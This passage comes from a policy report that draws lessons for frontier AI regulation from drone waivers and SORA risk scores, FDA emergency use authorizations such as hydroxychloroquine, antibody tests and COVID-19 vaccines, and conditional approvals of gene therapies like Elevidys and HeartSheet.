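8. It considers what would happen if the drone flew away. In three minutes at full speed, the drone would cover 30 × 180 = 5,400 metres. If the average population density over that distance is below 50,000 people per square kilometre, and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the flight area, the lowest containment requirement applies.
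9. It finds out how thoroughly it must meet 17 safety objectives. At level III, the demand is high for one of them (sound operating procedures), medium for nine and low for six. The last, on building essential components to an airworthiness standard, does not apply until level IV.
10. It assembles the evidence and submits it.

For a low demand, the company can usually just declare that it complies. For a medium one, it normally has to supply evidence, and for a high one, the authority or a body the authority has chosen must verify the claim. Small changes to the flight can greatly affect how much proof the company needs.

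| Version of the flight | Ground risk | Air risk | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | *b* | III |
| Without the parachute | 5 | *b* | IV |
| With neither safeguard | 6 | *b* | V |
| Over a dense city, with both safeguards | 5 | *b* | IV |
| In the busiest class of airspace | 4 | *d* | VI |

The parachute also affects how the drone's design is checked. At level III, a national authority may accept the manufacturer's own statement that the design complies. At level IV, EASA must examine the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, much like a crewed aircraft.

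The advantage over the American waivers is that a company can work out most of the requirements before it applies, and two authorities should reach similar answers. They may still differ because, according to EU Droneport, member states can keep accepting applications under the previous version for a time. EASA has also published ready-made assessments for common types of flight, so operators of those flights do not need to repeat the whole calculation. Like the template exemptions in the United States, these assessments turn frequent individual cases into something closer to a general rule.

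SORA leaves out some dangers, including collisions between drones, security threats and damage to critical infrastructure. Its calculations also depend on knowing how many people live under a route and how large an area a falling drone could hit. Regulators of frontier AI don't have an agreed target like one death per million hours, or comparable data to estimate the risk.

### What the exemptions taught, and what they cost

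The FAA planned to learn from exemptions and waivers by recording which limits companies most often wanted to exceed and which safeguards they used. It would then compare the conditions it had imposed with accident reports and inspectors' observations. The example of night flights suggests this could work, since the FAA relaxed its limit on them, which was the limit applicants had most often asked it to waive.

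A regulator can learn only about the flights it allows, so the exemptions could show that daytime flights within sight were reasonably safe, but not whether every condition was necessary. The FAA also did little follow-up. In December 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency did not verify whether exemption holders understood or followed their conditions.

Individual review was slow even when the answer was predictable. Applicants had to file 120 days before they wanted to fly, and the FAA took more than ten months to grant the first thousand requests. Grants peaked at 419 in October 2015, according to an industry association's analysis reported by Precision Farming Dealer. About 90% of the nearly 3,000 companies in that analysis had annual revenue below $1 million, so many of the firms that had to wait were the least able to absorb the delay.

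The system also treated similar flights differently. Congress had barred the FAA from regulating most hobby flights, so a person could photograph a house for fun but needed an exemption to sell the picture. The FAA agreed that the purpose of a flight did not affect its risk. Land surveyors in Wisconsin complained that public universities could get a separate kind of authorization and were using it to win customers before private firms could compete. The FAA replied that Congress had created that distinction.

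Some of the most serious known drone collisions involved pilots flying without permission. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York, and in January 2025 another drone damaged an aircraft fighting a wildfire in Los Angeles. Both pilots had flown their drones out of sight in restricted airspace. Stricter conditions on exemptions would not have prevented either collision, because neither pilot had applied for an exemption.

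Companies with permission to fly have had accidents too. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, flying one behind the other, hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The FAA cannot easily calculate an accident rate for commercial drone flights, because Part 107 requires pilots to report serious injuries and damage of $500 or more but not the hours they fly.

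## Emergency authorizations

A company that wanted an exemption for its drones could wait months for an answer. When a disease is spreading or a flood has cut off a town, people can die during that wait, so some laws give regulators a faster procedure for emergencies only. An emergency authorization permits the use of an unapproved product during a declared emergency, based on a lower standard of evidence. Conditional approval also rests on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't require an emergency, and it lets a company market its product on the condition that it supplies the missing evidence later.

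### How section 564 works

The best-known emergency power, section 564 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has existed since 2004 and covers drugs, vaccines, tests and other medical devices. The law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, requires five steps.

1. An official determines that an emergency exists or that there is a significant potential for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security can do this for a heightened risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, the Secretary of Defense for certain threats to US forces, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a public health emergency. The formal identification of a "material threat" is a fourth ground.
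2. The HHS Secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a type of product, such as diagnostic tests.
3. The FDA examines each product. It must conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved alternative is available.
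4. The FDA sets conditions. Doctors and patients must learn that the authorization is for emergency use and how much remains unknown, and patients must know they can refuse. Manufacturers must keep records, and somebody must report harmful effects. The FDA can also limit who may supply or receive the product.
5. The FDA reviews the authorization periodically and can change or revoke it. Otherwise it lasts until the HHS Secretary ends the declaration.

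Emergency authorization relaxes ordinary approval mainly through its "may be effective" test. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) quote FDA guidance under which this test requires less evidence than the effectiveness standard for ordinary approval. The FDA has to weigh potential benefits against potential risks, so it can authorize a product while both are still partly guesses.

Officials also have a lot of freedom over the declaration, because the law leaves these decisions to their discretion and a potential emergency is enough. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* includes an August 2025 declaration that allowed emergency authorizations for animal drugs against New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) was based on a 15 July 2026 finding of an actual or potential military emergency.

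Section 564 sets no date on which a declaration must end. If an authorization lasts more than a year, HHS must explain to the manufacturer in writing what is preventing full approval. HHS made its first COVID-19 declaration, for tests, on 4 February 2020. According to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), the declarations for devices, including tests, will end on 26 December 2026 and the one for drugs and vaccines on 29 June 2027. Both dates fall more than three years after the government ended the separate public health emergency in May 2023.

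### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for hospitalized COVID-19 patients who could not join a clinical trial. The FDA (2020) later wrote that it had used laboratory studies suggesting that the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China that described improvement compared with an unspecified control group, and a non-randomized French study of 20 patients that found the amount of virus fell. The FDA assumed that less virus would mean better recovery, so it used viral load as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that replaces the benefit that matters because it can be observed sooner.

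There were reasons to act. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, which threatened supplies for trials and for patients who took them for approved uses such as lupus, and the side effects were well known. But there was also political pressure. Over four days in early April, the White House ordered 23 million tablets sent to a dozen states and set aside the FDA's mandatory safety controls, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by The Nation Thailand as *White House sidestepped FDA to distribute hydroxychloroquine to pharmacies, documents show*.

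Hospitals were supposed to report what happened to each patient. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, but the government had outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Nobody knew how many courses had reached hospitals. About 32% of the reported patients had died, but without a comparison group the FDA could not tell whether the drug had helped, harmed or made no difference.

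RECOVERY, a randomized British trial, settled the question in June. Of 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 given only usual care. The 95% confidence interval for the relative change in the risk of death ran from a 2% reduction to a 26% increase, which nearly ruled out a useful benefit.

The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, after 79 days. By then its pharmacologists had also reread the laboratory papers it had relied on in March and concluded that the authorized doses would probably leave too little of the drug in the lungs to affect the virus. A closer reading in March could have exposed the problem before any tablets left the stockpile. The government still had 63 million tablets, according to Pharmafile's *US Strategic National Stockpile now has 66 million hydroxychloroquine pills*.

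### Antibody tests

Antibody tests look for signs of a past infection. On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell them without an emergency authorization. A company had to check the test's accuracy itself, notify the FDA, and state that the test had not been reviewed by the FDA and could not diagnose a current infection. The FDA expected laboratories to use these tests mainly for research and wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests. The policy was therefore closer to the FAA's lenient enforcement of Remote ID than to an authorization.

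Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had notified the FDA, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) reports that 164 commercial tests were on sale by the end of April, and that the FDA had reviewed only 12 antibody tests when it changed the policy. It also describes sellers falsely claiming FDA approval or offering their tests for diagnosis. Because the companies had no authorization, no conditions required them to report poor performance.

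On 4 May the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within 10 business days. It also set minimum accuracy levels, reported in BioWorld's *FDA’s Stenzel highlights sensitivity, specificity for COVID-19 antibody testing* as 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A test at those levels detects 90% of people who have antibodies and gives a negative result for 95% of those who don't.

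Even a test that accurate can mislead. Suppose 500 people in a town of 10,000 have had the virus. The test correctly identifies 450 of them, but it also gives false positives to 5% of the other 9,500, or 475 people. More than half of the positive results are wrong. Researchers can correct for this when estimating how far the virus has spread, but someone who gets a false positive cannot, and may take it as proof of immunity. The FDA's original limits on use were therefore sensible, but the agency had few ways to enforce them against so many sellers.

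By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its public list, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on an import alert. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, called the March 2020 policy "flawed" and said they would not have allowed sales without review had they known the result (article excerpted in Precision Vaccinations, *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*, 2021).

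Requiring review also has drawbacks. In February 2020 the only authorized diagnostic test for COVID-19 came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and many laboratories could not get it to work. On 21 February the FDA learned that only seven public health laboratories were using it. Once other developers applied, the FDA received more than 100 applications a month, about as many as the responsible division normally handles in a year.

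The government eventually found a faster way to check antibody tests. The National Cancer Institute ran them on a fixed set of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without, and the FDA used the results in its decisions. By early 2021 the FDA had found inadequate performance data in two-thirds of the requests evaluated this way. Shuren and Stenzel recommended setting up such laboratories before the next outbreak, which would shorten the review without relying on manufacturers to evaluate their own tests.

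### COVID-19 vaccines

The FDA published its requirements for vaccines before any company had results. On 6 October 2020 it asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose and at least five severe cases of COVID-19 among volunteers who received a placebo, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). The follow-up was meant to catch side effects that appear weeks after an injection. The severe cases would help show whether a vaccine prevented serious illness as well as mild symptoms.

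The timetable made authorization before the November presidential election unlikely. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) recounts that news outlets had reported the White House was blocking the guidance. The FDA disclosed part of the guidance in papers for an advisory meeting and released the rest hours later. Two FDA vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that public confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were.

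Pfizer and BioNTech's main analysis covered 36,523 people, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA approves distribution of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine*. Eight of the 18,198 who received the vaccine developed COVID-19, against 162 of the 18,325 who received a placebo. The vaccine's efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two rates:

1 − (8 / 18,198) ÷ (162 / 18,325) ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

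The FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December, one day after its outside advisers voted. RAPS's *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine* notes that Britain, Canada, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had already cleared it. Thousands of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day. The follow-up requirement probably accounted for little of the delay, because Pfizer had the safety data and applied on 20 November, 11 days after announcing its first results. Under a looser rule, though, it might have analysed the trial sooner.

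Two months of follow-up did not reveal a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, that health officials recognised only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated. The authorization required vaccinators and Pfizer to report serious adverse events. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, and its *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) records the end of the vaccine's emergency authorization.

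### Why the results differed

| Product | Permission | Evidence beforehand | FDA review first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 28 March 2020 | Laboratory work and small studies without random assignment | Yes | Revoked after 79 days |
| Antibody tests | 16 March 2020 | Each company's own checks | No | Policy tightened after 49 days; 225 tests delisted by February 2021 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 11 December 2020 | Randomised trial with 36,523 people in the main analysis | Yes, with outside advisers | Full approval in August 2021 |

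The FDA based its vaccine decision on a fair comparison between people who had received the product and people who had not. It had also set the amount of evidence it required before anyone knew the results, so everyone would have noticed if it had lowered the requirement for a favoured product. Political pressure does not explain the difference between the vaccine and hydroxychloroquine decisions, since the White House pressed the FDA over both. Review alone does not explain it either, because the FDA also reviewed hydroxychloroquine.

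The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier decisions. Vaccines go to healthy people, which justifies asking for more evidence, and nobody had finished a large trial of any COVID-19 treatment in March 2020. But the government could have sent its hydroxychloroquine first to hospitals that were running randomised trials. Distributing 2.4 million courses from the stockpile did not establish whether the drug worked, but the RECOVERY trial did so with fewer than 5,000 patients.

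### Emergency use for one patient

A doctor can also ask the FDA to let a single patient have an unapproved treatment. The request is based on that patient's condition, so no official has to declare an emergency. The disease must be serious or immediately life-threatening, the patient must have no satisfactory alternative, and the possible benefit must justify the risk. If there is no time for a written application, the FDA can agree by telephone and the doctor sends the application within 15 working days.

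KJ Muldoon, born in Pennsylvania in August 2024, received the most striking treatment under this procedure. He had severe CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disorder that prevents the liver from clearing the ammonia the body produces when it breaks down protein. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. A liver transplant can help, but ammonia may damage the brain before a baby is large enough for the operation.

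Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania and their colleagues designed a treatment for KJ's own mutation. It was a base editor, a molecule that changes one letter of DNA, carried to the liver in tiny particles of fat.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Doctors diagnose KJ within days of birth |
| 14 February 2025 | The team applies to the FDA |
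| 21 February 2025 | The FDA agrees |
| 25 February 2025 | First dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight |
| March 2025 | Second dose, 0.3 milligrams per kilogram |
| April 2025 | Third dose |
| June 2025 | KJ goes home after 307 days in hospital |

The FDA accepted evidence that included no human trial. The team had corrected the mutation in human cells, treated mice that carried it, tested the treatment's safety in monkeys and looked for unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. In the mice, the editor had corrected the mutation in up to 42% of the liver DNA. The low first dose limited the potential harm if these results did not hold in a child.

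In the seven weeks after the first dose, KJ could eat more protein, and the doctors halved the dose of a drug that controls ammonia. KJ also survived viral infections that would have been dangerous before treatment. The doctors did not take a liver sample because of the risk, so they do not know how many cells the treatment corrected. One child's improvement cannot show how well the method would work in others, or for how long.

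The FDA had less human evidence for KJ's treatment than for hydroxychloroquine. But a mistake would have harmed only one patient, whose parents had consented and whose doctors checked the result daily, while hydroxychloroquine went from the stockpile to hospitals that mostly did not report back. The authorization procedure is hard to repeat on a large scale because each patient needs a new application. The FDA has since tried to reduce this difficulty with a separate pathway for personalised treatments.

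### Drone flights after a disaster

The FAA has a similar procedure for drone flights that serve a "special governmental interest". Fire services, utilities, news organisations and others responding to a disaster can request permission to fly in restricted airspace or beyond the pilot's sight. After Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017, the FAA issued more than 70 authorizations in about a week, most within hours of the request. Operators used drones to inspect roads, railway lines, refineries and power lines.

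The FAA can answer an emergency drone request quickly because it has done much of the work beforehand. An applicant must already hold a drone pilot's certificate or a public agency's authorization, so officials only have to decide whether the proposed flight would endanger helicopters and other aircraft nearby. The FDA had no list of already qualified companies when more than a hundred antibody tests arrived at once.

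### An emergency permission for AI

The EU's AI Act already allows emergency authorizations. Under Article 46, a national authority can permit the use of a high-risk AI system for a limited period while the usual assessment is completed, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, police and civil protection services can start using a system first and apply for authorization without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results. Article 46 does not cover general-purpose models, and companies have little need for it until the postponed high-risk duties begin.

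An emergency authorization for a frontier model would need to be an exception to some restriction. Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can find and exploit serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. A government with the legal power to do so could forbid general release and authorize early access for the people who maintain that software, so they can repair it before attackers have a comparable model. The United States has come close to this, with a June 2026 order against two AI models and early access for some cyber defenders.

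Most of section 564 would carry over. To judge whether the model "may be effective", officials could run it on programs with known but unpublished flaws and count the flaws it finds and the false alarms it raises, much as the National Cancer Institute did with its blood samples. They could keep a register of vetted defenders in advance, as the FAA in effect does with pilots, and require them to log their use of the model and report what they find. The permission would lose its purpose once a publicly available model could do the same work, which, at the current pace of AI progress, might happen before the defenders had finished.

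Risk would be harder to weigh for an AI model than for an emergency drug. A patient can refuse the drug, and most of the danger falls on that patient. If an attacker steals a defender's login to the model, the victims are people who never agreed to the risk. Wider access helps defenders repair more software but also gives attackers more logins to steal.

There is also no agreed definition of an AI emergency. Existing laws define risks and incidents that companies must plan for or report. California's SB 53, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the possibility that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A government that waited for harm on that scale would give defenders access only after the attack. Section 564 avoids this by allowing a declaration when there is a "significant potential" for an emergency, but almost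 any frontier model with strong cyber abilities would meet that test. Officials could declare an emergency at each release and never end it, or use the declaration to give a favoured company or agency a model that its rivals cannot have.

A workable definition of an emergency would probably have to name a capability that testers can measure, require evidence that existing defences against it are inadequate, and set an end date. The official who declares the emergency should also be separate from whoever wants access. The request to authorize hydroxychloroquine came from an office of HHS, the department that had declared the emergency and that includes the FDA.

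## Conditional approval on incomplete evidence: gene therapy

KJ Muldoon's doctors needed permission to treat only one child, but a company that wants to sell a gene therapy to every suitable patient needs marketing approval. Regulators normally grant this only after trials show that patients benefit. Conditional approval lets the company start selling sooner, often based on a surrogate endpoint.

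### Why gene therapies arrive with little evidence

Gene therapies add, replace or edit genetic material in a patient's cells. Most treat rare inherited diseases, so a company may find only a few dozen suitable patients. Parents whose child is getting worse are also reluctant to risk a placebo. Many companies therefore treat everyone in the trial and compare the results with records of untreated patients.

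Small trials can easily miss a serious side effect. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, then at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for larger trials. A trial of 100 patients with no cases rules out only rates above about 3%, and with seven patients the limit is 35%.

Benefit is hard to measure because many of these diseases progress slowly and unevenly. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys muscle, often keep gaining skills until they are about six or seven. A treated boy and an untreated boy can therefore both improve during a one-year trial, even if their conditions will later differ. Regulators have no agreed one-year measurement that predicts how either boy will be at age 20.

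Doctors also cannot reverse most gene therapies. The FDA approved Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal childhood brain disease, in September 2022. By August 2025, 10 of the 67 trial participants had developed blood cancer, some of them years after treatment. Patients who receive a gene through a modified virus usually develop antibodies to that virus, which can prevent a second dose or a better treatment that uses a similar virus. A regulator that withdraws such a product protects only the people who have not yet received it.

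### Three systems

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. The product must treat a serious condition and offer an advantage over existing treatments. Its effect on a surrogate endpoint must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. This is a lower requirement than for a validated surrogate, which researchers have already shown to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory study. If the study fails, the approval remains in force until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

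Withdrawal used to be very slow. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress passed a law in December 2022 to address such delays. The FDA can now require a confirmatory study to be under way before it approves a product. By the time of approval, it must set the study's conditions, such as enrolment targets and completion dates. Companies must report progress about every six months. The law also created a faster withdrawal procedure, in which the company can meet senior officials and appeal in writing but no longer gets a lengthy formal hearing.

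The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) must conclude that the product's benefits outweigh its risks, that it meets an unmet need, that the company will probably be able to supply full data, and that patients gain more from having it now than they risk from the missing evidence. The authorisation lasts one year, and to renew it the company must show progress on its "specific obligations", which are usually studies with deadlines. The EU has a separate authorisation for products on which nobody could ever collect full data, for instance because the disease is too rare.

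Japan introduced its conditional approval system in November 2014 for regenerative products, which include cell and gene therapies. Cells differ from patient to patient, so legislators thought large uniform trials would be hard to run. The health ministry can approve a product if early data suggest it is safe and likely to work. The company must apply again before a fixed term ends, using data from patients treated in the meantime.

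| | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the start | Effect on a surrogate or early clinical measure reasonably likely to predict benefit | Benefits judged greater than risks on incomplete data | Efficacy likely, with early safety data |
| How long it lasts | No fixed end | One year, renewable | Up to seven years, with a possible extension of up to three |
| What the company owes | A confirmatory study and regular progress reports | Specific obligations, checked at each renewal | A study after approval and a new application |
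| If the evidence disappoints | The FDA must act to withdraw the product | The European Commission can refuse renewal | The approval lapses unless the ministry grants a full one |

### The case for early access

Supporters of conditional approval point out that waiting can also do permanent harm. A boy with Duchenne loses muscle that no current treatment can restore, so by the time a five-year trial proves that a drug works, it may be too late to help him. Patients treated early gain more on average than they lose if the surrogate predicts benefit, and if it doesn't, the confirmatory study shows this and the regulator removes the product.

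This argument holds only if the surrogate predicts benefit and somebody enforces the follow-up. If the surrogate doesn't predict benefit, early patients take the risks for nothing, and without enforced follow-up, nobody finds out and later patients take the same risks. Public insurers may also pay for a useless product with money that could have gone to effective care.

### Elevidys

Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne made by the American company Sarepta, tested both premises. Boys with Duchenne cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells when they contract. Most need a wheelchair by their early teens and die in their twenties or thirties. The dystrophin gene is too long to fit inside the virus Sarepta uses for delivery, so Elevidys carries instructions for a much shorter version of the protein, called micro-dystrophin. Patients receive one infusion, at a US list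 price of $3.2 million.

Sarepta used the amount of micro-dystrophin in muscle as its surrogate endpoint. Some FDA reviewers objected that healthy people do not have this protein. Finding it in a biopsy proved that the gene had reached the muscle and was producing protein there, but not that the shortened protein protected the muscle as natural dystrophin does.

Sarepta had also run a randomised trial of 41 boys aged four to seven, scored on a 34-point scale of movements such as standing up and climbing steps. After 48 weeks, treated boys had gained 1.7 points and boys on placebo 0.9, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Among the 16 boys aged four and five, the difference was larger. In May 2023 the FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval. On 22 June, Peter Marks, who led the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled its reviewers and approved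 Elevidys for boys aged four and five who could walk.

The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, was already fully enrolled, as the 2022 reforms encourage, and its first results arrived little more than four months later. *AAV gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Mendell et al., 2024) reports that among 125 boys aged four to seven, the treated group gained 2.57 points in a year and the placebo group 1.92. EMBARK missed its main endpoint because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.65-point difference, −0.45 to 1.74, included zero.

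Some secondary results were better, including how much treated boys improved in the time they took to rise from the floor. Statisticians are cautious about such findings after the main endpoint has failed, because each extra measure adds another chance of a false positive. With five independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. This figure is only a rough guide for EMBARK because its measures are related.

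Marks found the secondary results persuasive and again overruled FDA reviewers. On 20 June 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. The accelerated approval again relied on micro-dystrophin as a surrogate, after a randomised trial had failed to confirm that it predicted better movement, and extended its use to older patients with more advanced disease.

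In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a 16-year-old had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and in June it reported a second such death. Neither boy could walk. Doctors set the dose by body weight, so older patients generally receive more of the virus. Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to American patients who could not walk, about a year after the FDA approved it for them.

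On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to halt all shipments, after a man had also died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. On 28 July the FDA said deliveries could resume for patients who could walk, after concluding that Elevidys had not caused the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil.

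The FDA (2025) made the lasting changes on 14 November 2025, when it removed patients who cannot walk from the approval and added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver failure. Patients must now stay close to a suitable hospital for at least two months after the infusion. Sarepta had said in July that it had agreed to such a warning, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025), so the formal change took about four months.

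| Date | Patients who can walk | Patients who cannot walk |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Accelerated approval, ages 4 and 5 | Not approved |
| June 2024 | Full approval, age 4 and over | Accelerated approval, age 4 and over |
| November 2025 | Full approval, age 4 and over, with a boxed warning | No longer approved |

The only remaining approval is therefore a full one, which no longer depends on a confirmatory study. The FDA did order Sarepta to monitor 200 patients for liver injury for at least a year after treatment. If a harm affects 1% of patients, a study of that size has an 87% chance of including at least one case. But the study is about liver injury and has no untreated group, so it cannot establish whether Elevidys helps boys move.

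Elevidys may still help, because EMBARK's confidence interval allows for a modest benefit and one year may be too short to see the effect in young boys. Sarepta has since reported that treated boys did better over three years than similar boys in other studies. That difference could also reflect extra effort by families and doctors with a new treatment, or differences between boys who enter a gene therapy trial and those who do not. EMBARK's placebo group received Elevidys after the first year, so the trial cannot provide a longer randomised comparison.

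European and Japanese regulators considered much of the same evidence. In May 2025 Japan granted conditional approval for children aged three to seven who can walk. In July the EMA's medicines committee recommended against a conditional authorisation, because EMBARK had not shown an effect on movement. By July 2026 sales were falling and Sarepta had hired a new chief executive, according to Fidler's *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (2026).

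### Japan's expired approvals and their successors

In September 2015, HeartSheet, made by the company Terumo, became one of the first products to receive conditional approval in Japan. Doctors took muscle cells from the patient's thigh, grew them into thin sheets and placed the sheets on the failing heart. The main trial had seven patients and no comparison group. An editorial in *Nature* that December objected that Japan was making patients pay for clinical trials, since sales after approval would fund the missing research.

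The ministry gave Terumo five years to complete its study of HeartSheet and later added three because the company was treating patients too slowly. Terumo eventually compared 49 treated patients with about 100 others. In July 2024 an expert panel concluded that the results did not show that HeartSheet worked, and Terumo took it off the market nearly nine years after the approval.

AnGes's gene therapy Collategene carried a gene meant to grow new blood vessels in the legs of people with severely blocked arteries. Its early evidence was stronger than HeartSheet's. In a Japanese randomised trial of about 40 people, 70% of treated patients improved, compared with 31% on placebo. The ministry granted it conditional approval for five years in March 2019. The post-approval study did not reproduce the earlier result, and AnGes withdrew its application for full approval in June 2024.

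Japan's system removed both products. Under the time limit, Terumo and AnGes had to prove that their treatments worked, whereas the FDA had to prove that Makena should be taken off the market. But patients and public insurance spent years paying for two treatments with no confirmed benefit. The extension for HeartSheet also showed that when regulators set a deadline without checking progress, a company that collects data slowly can gain extra time on the market.

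In March 2026 the ministry granted seven-year conditional approval to two products made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are reprogrammed adult cells. Sumitomo Pharma's Amchepry replaces some of the brain cells that people with Parkinson's disease lose. In its main trial, seven patients received the cells, and four of the six assessed for efficacy moved better while off their usual medication. Cuorips's ReHeart, a sheet of heart muscle cells, was tested in eight patients. Yoshiki Sawa, the Osaka surgeon behind ReHeart, also helped to develop HeartSheet. Unlike HeartSheet, ReHeart contains heart cells, which gives it a better biological rationale, but the trials of both new products were about as small as the one that misled regulators in 2015.

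### How often the missing evidence arrives

The US health department's inspector general reviewed 278 accelerated approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

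*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) examined what the trials eventually found for 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63% to full approval, companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

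Only 43% of the 46 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. The share with full approval was higher because the FDA often accepted another indirect measure of benefit, such as how long a tumour took to grow. A drug can therefore pass its confirmatory test without anyone learning whether patients live longer or feel better.

In 2017, the EMA reported on its first ten years of conditional authorisations. It had granted 30, of which 11 had become standard authorisations after an average of four years. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional.

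| Review | Approvals covered | Completed or converted | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2022 | 278 in the US, all diseases | Not comparable with the other reviews | 104 with incomplete trials, 35 of them overdue |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 46 in the US, cancer only | 29 converted, 10 withdrawn | 7 |
| EMA, 2017 | 30 in the EU | 11 converted, 2 withdrawn | 17 |

Liu and colleagues excluded recent approvals, while the EMA counted some that were only months old, so the EMA's larger unresolved share does not mean that European companies are slower. All three reviews cover mostly or entirely products approved before the 2022 American reforms. Gene therapies may do worse than cancer drugs, because advanced cancer usually progresses within months or a few years and cancer trials can recruit hundreds of patients.

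### Do the premises hold?

HIV drugs provide the best support for the first premise. Researchers found that patients whose viral load fell under treatment were less likely to become ill or die, and repeated trials validated viral load as a surrogate. The researchers had many patients, several drugs and outcomes that appeared within a few years. A company with the first gene therapy for a rare disease has none of these, so its surrogate rests mainly on a biological argument.

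In September 2026 the FDA (2026) approved Fayuvi, the first treatment for children with Sanfilippo syndrome type A. These children cannot break down heparan sulfate, a substance that accumulates and damages the brain. Fayuvi's developer, Ultragenyx, had sought accelerated approval on evidence that the treatment lowered heparan sulfate levels. The biological argument for this surrogate is stronger than the one for micro-dystrophin, because heparan sulfate is involved in the damage, whereas micro-dystrophin is a new protein introduced by the treatment it is used to assess. Lowering heparan sulfate may still come too late for a child whose brain is already injured.

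The premise has now been tested with several Duchenne drugs. Besides Elevidys, Sarepta has three older drugs that the FDA approved because they slightly raised patients' own dystrophin: Exondys 51 in 2016, Vyondys 53 in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021. The confirmatory trial of Elevidys missed its main endpoint, and so did the joint confirmatory trial of Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, in November 2025. The increase in dystrophin in the joint trial may have been too small to help, or the trial may have measured too little too soon.

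EMBARK produced a result quickly because Sarepta had enrolled the boys before approval, when families had no other way to obtain the treatment. Few parents will accept a placebo once a product is on sale, so the FDA's 2022 power to require that confirmatory studies start early matters more than the reporting duties. But the FDA then widened the approval despite EMBARK's disappointing result. A confirmatory study protects patients only if the regulator decides beforehand what result would count as failure.

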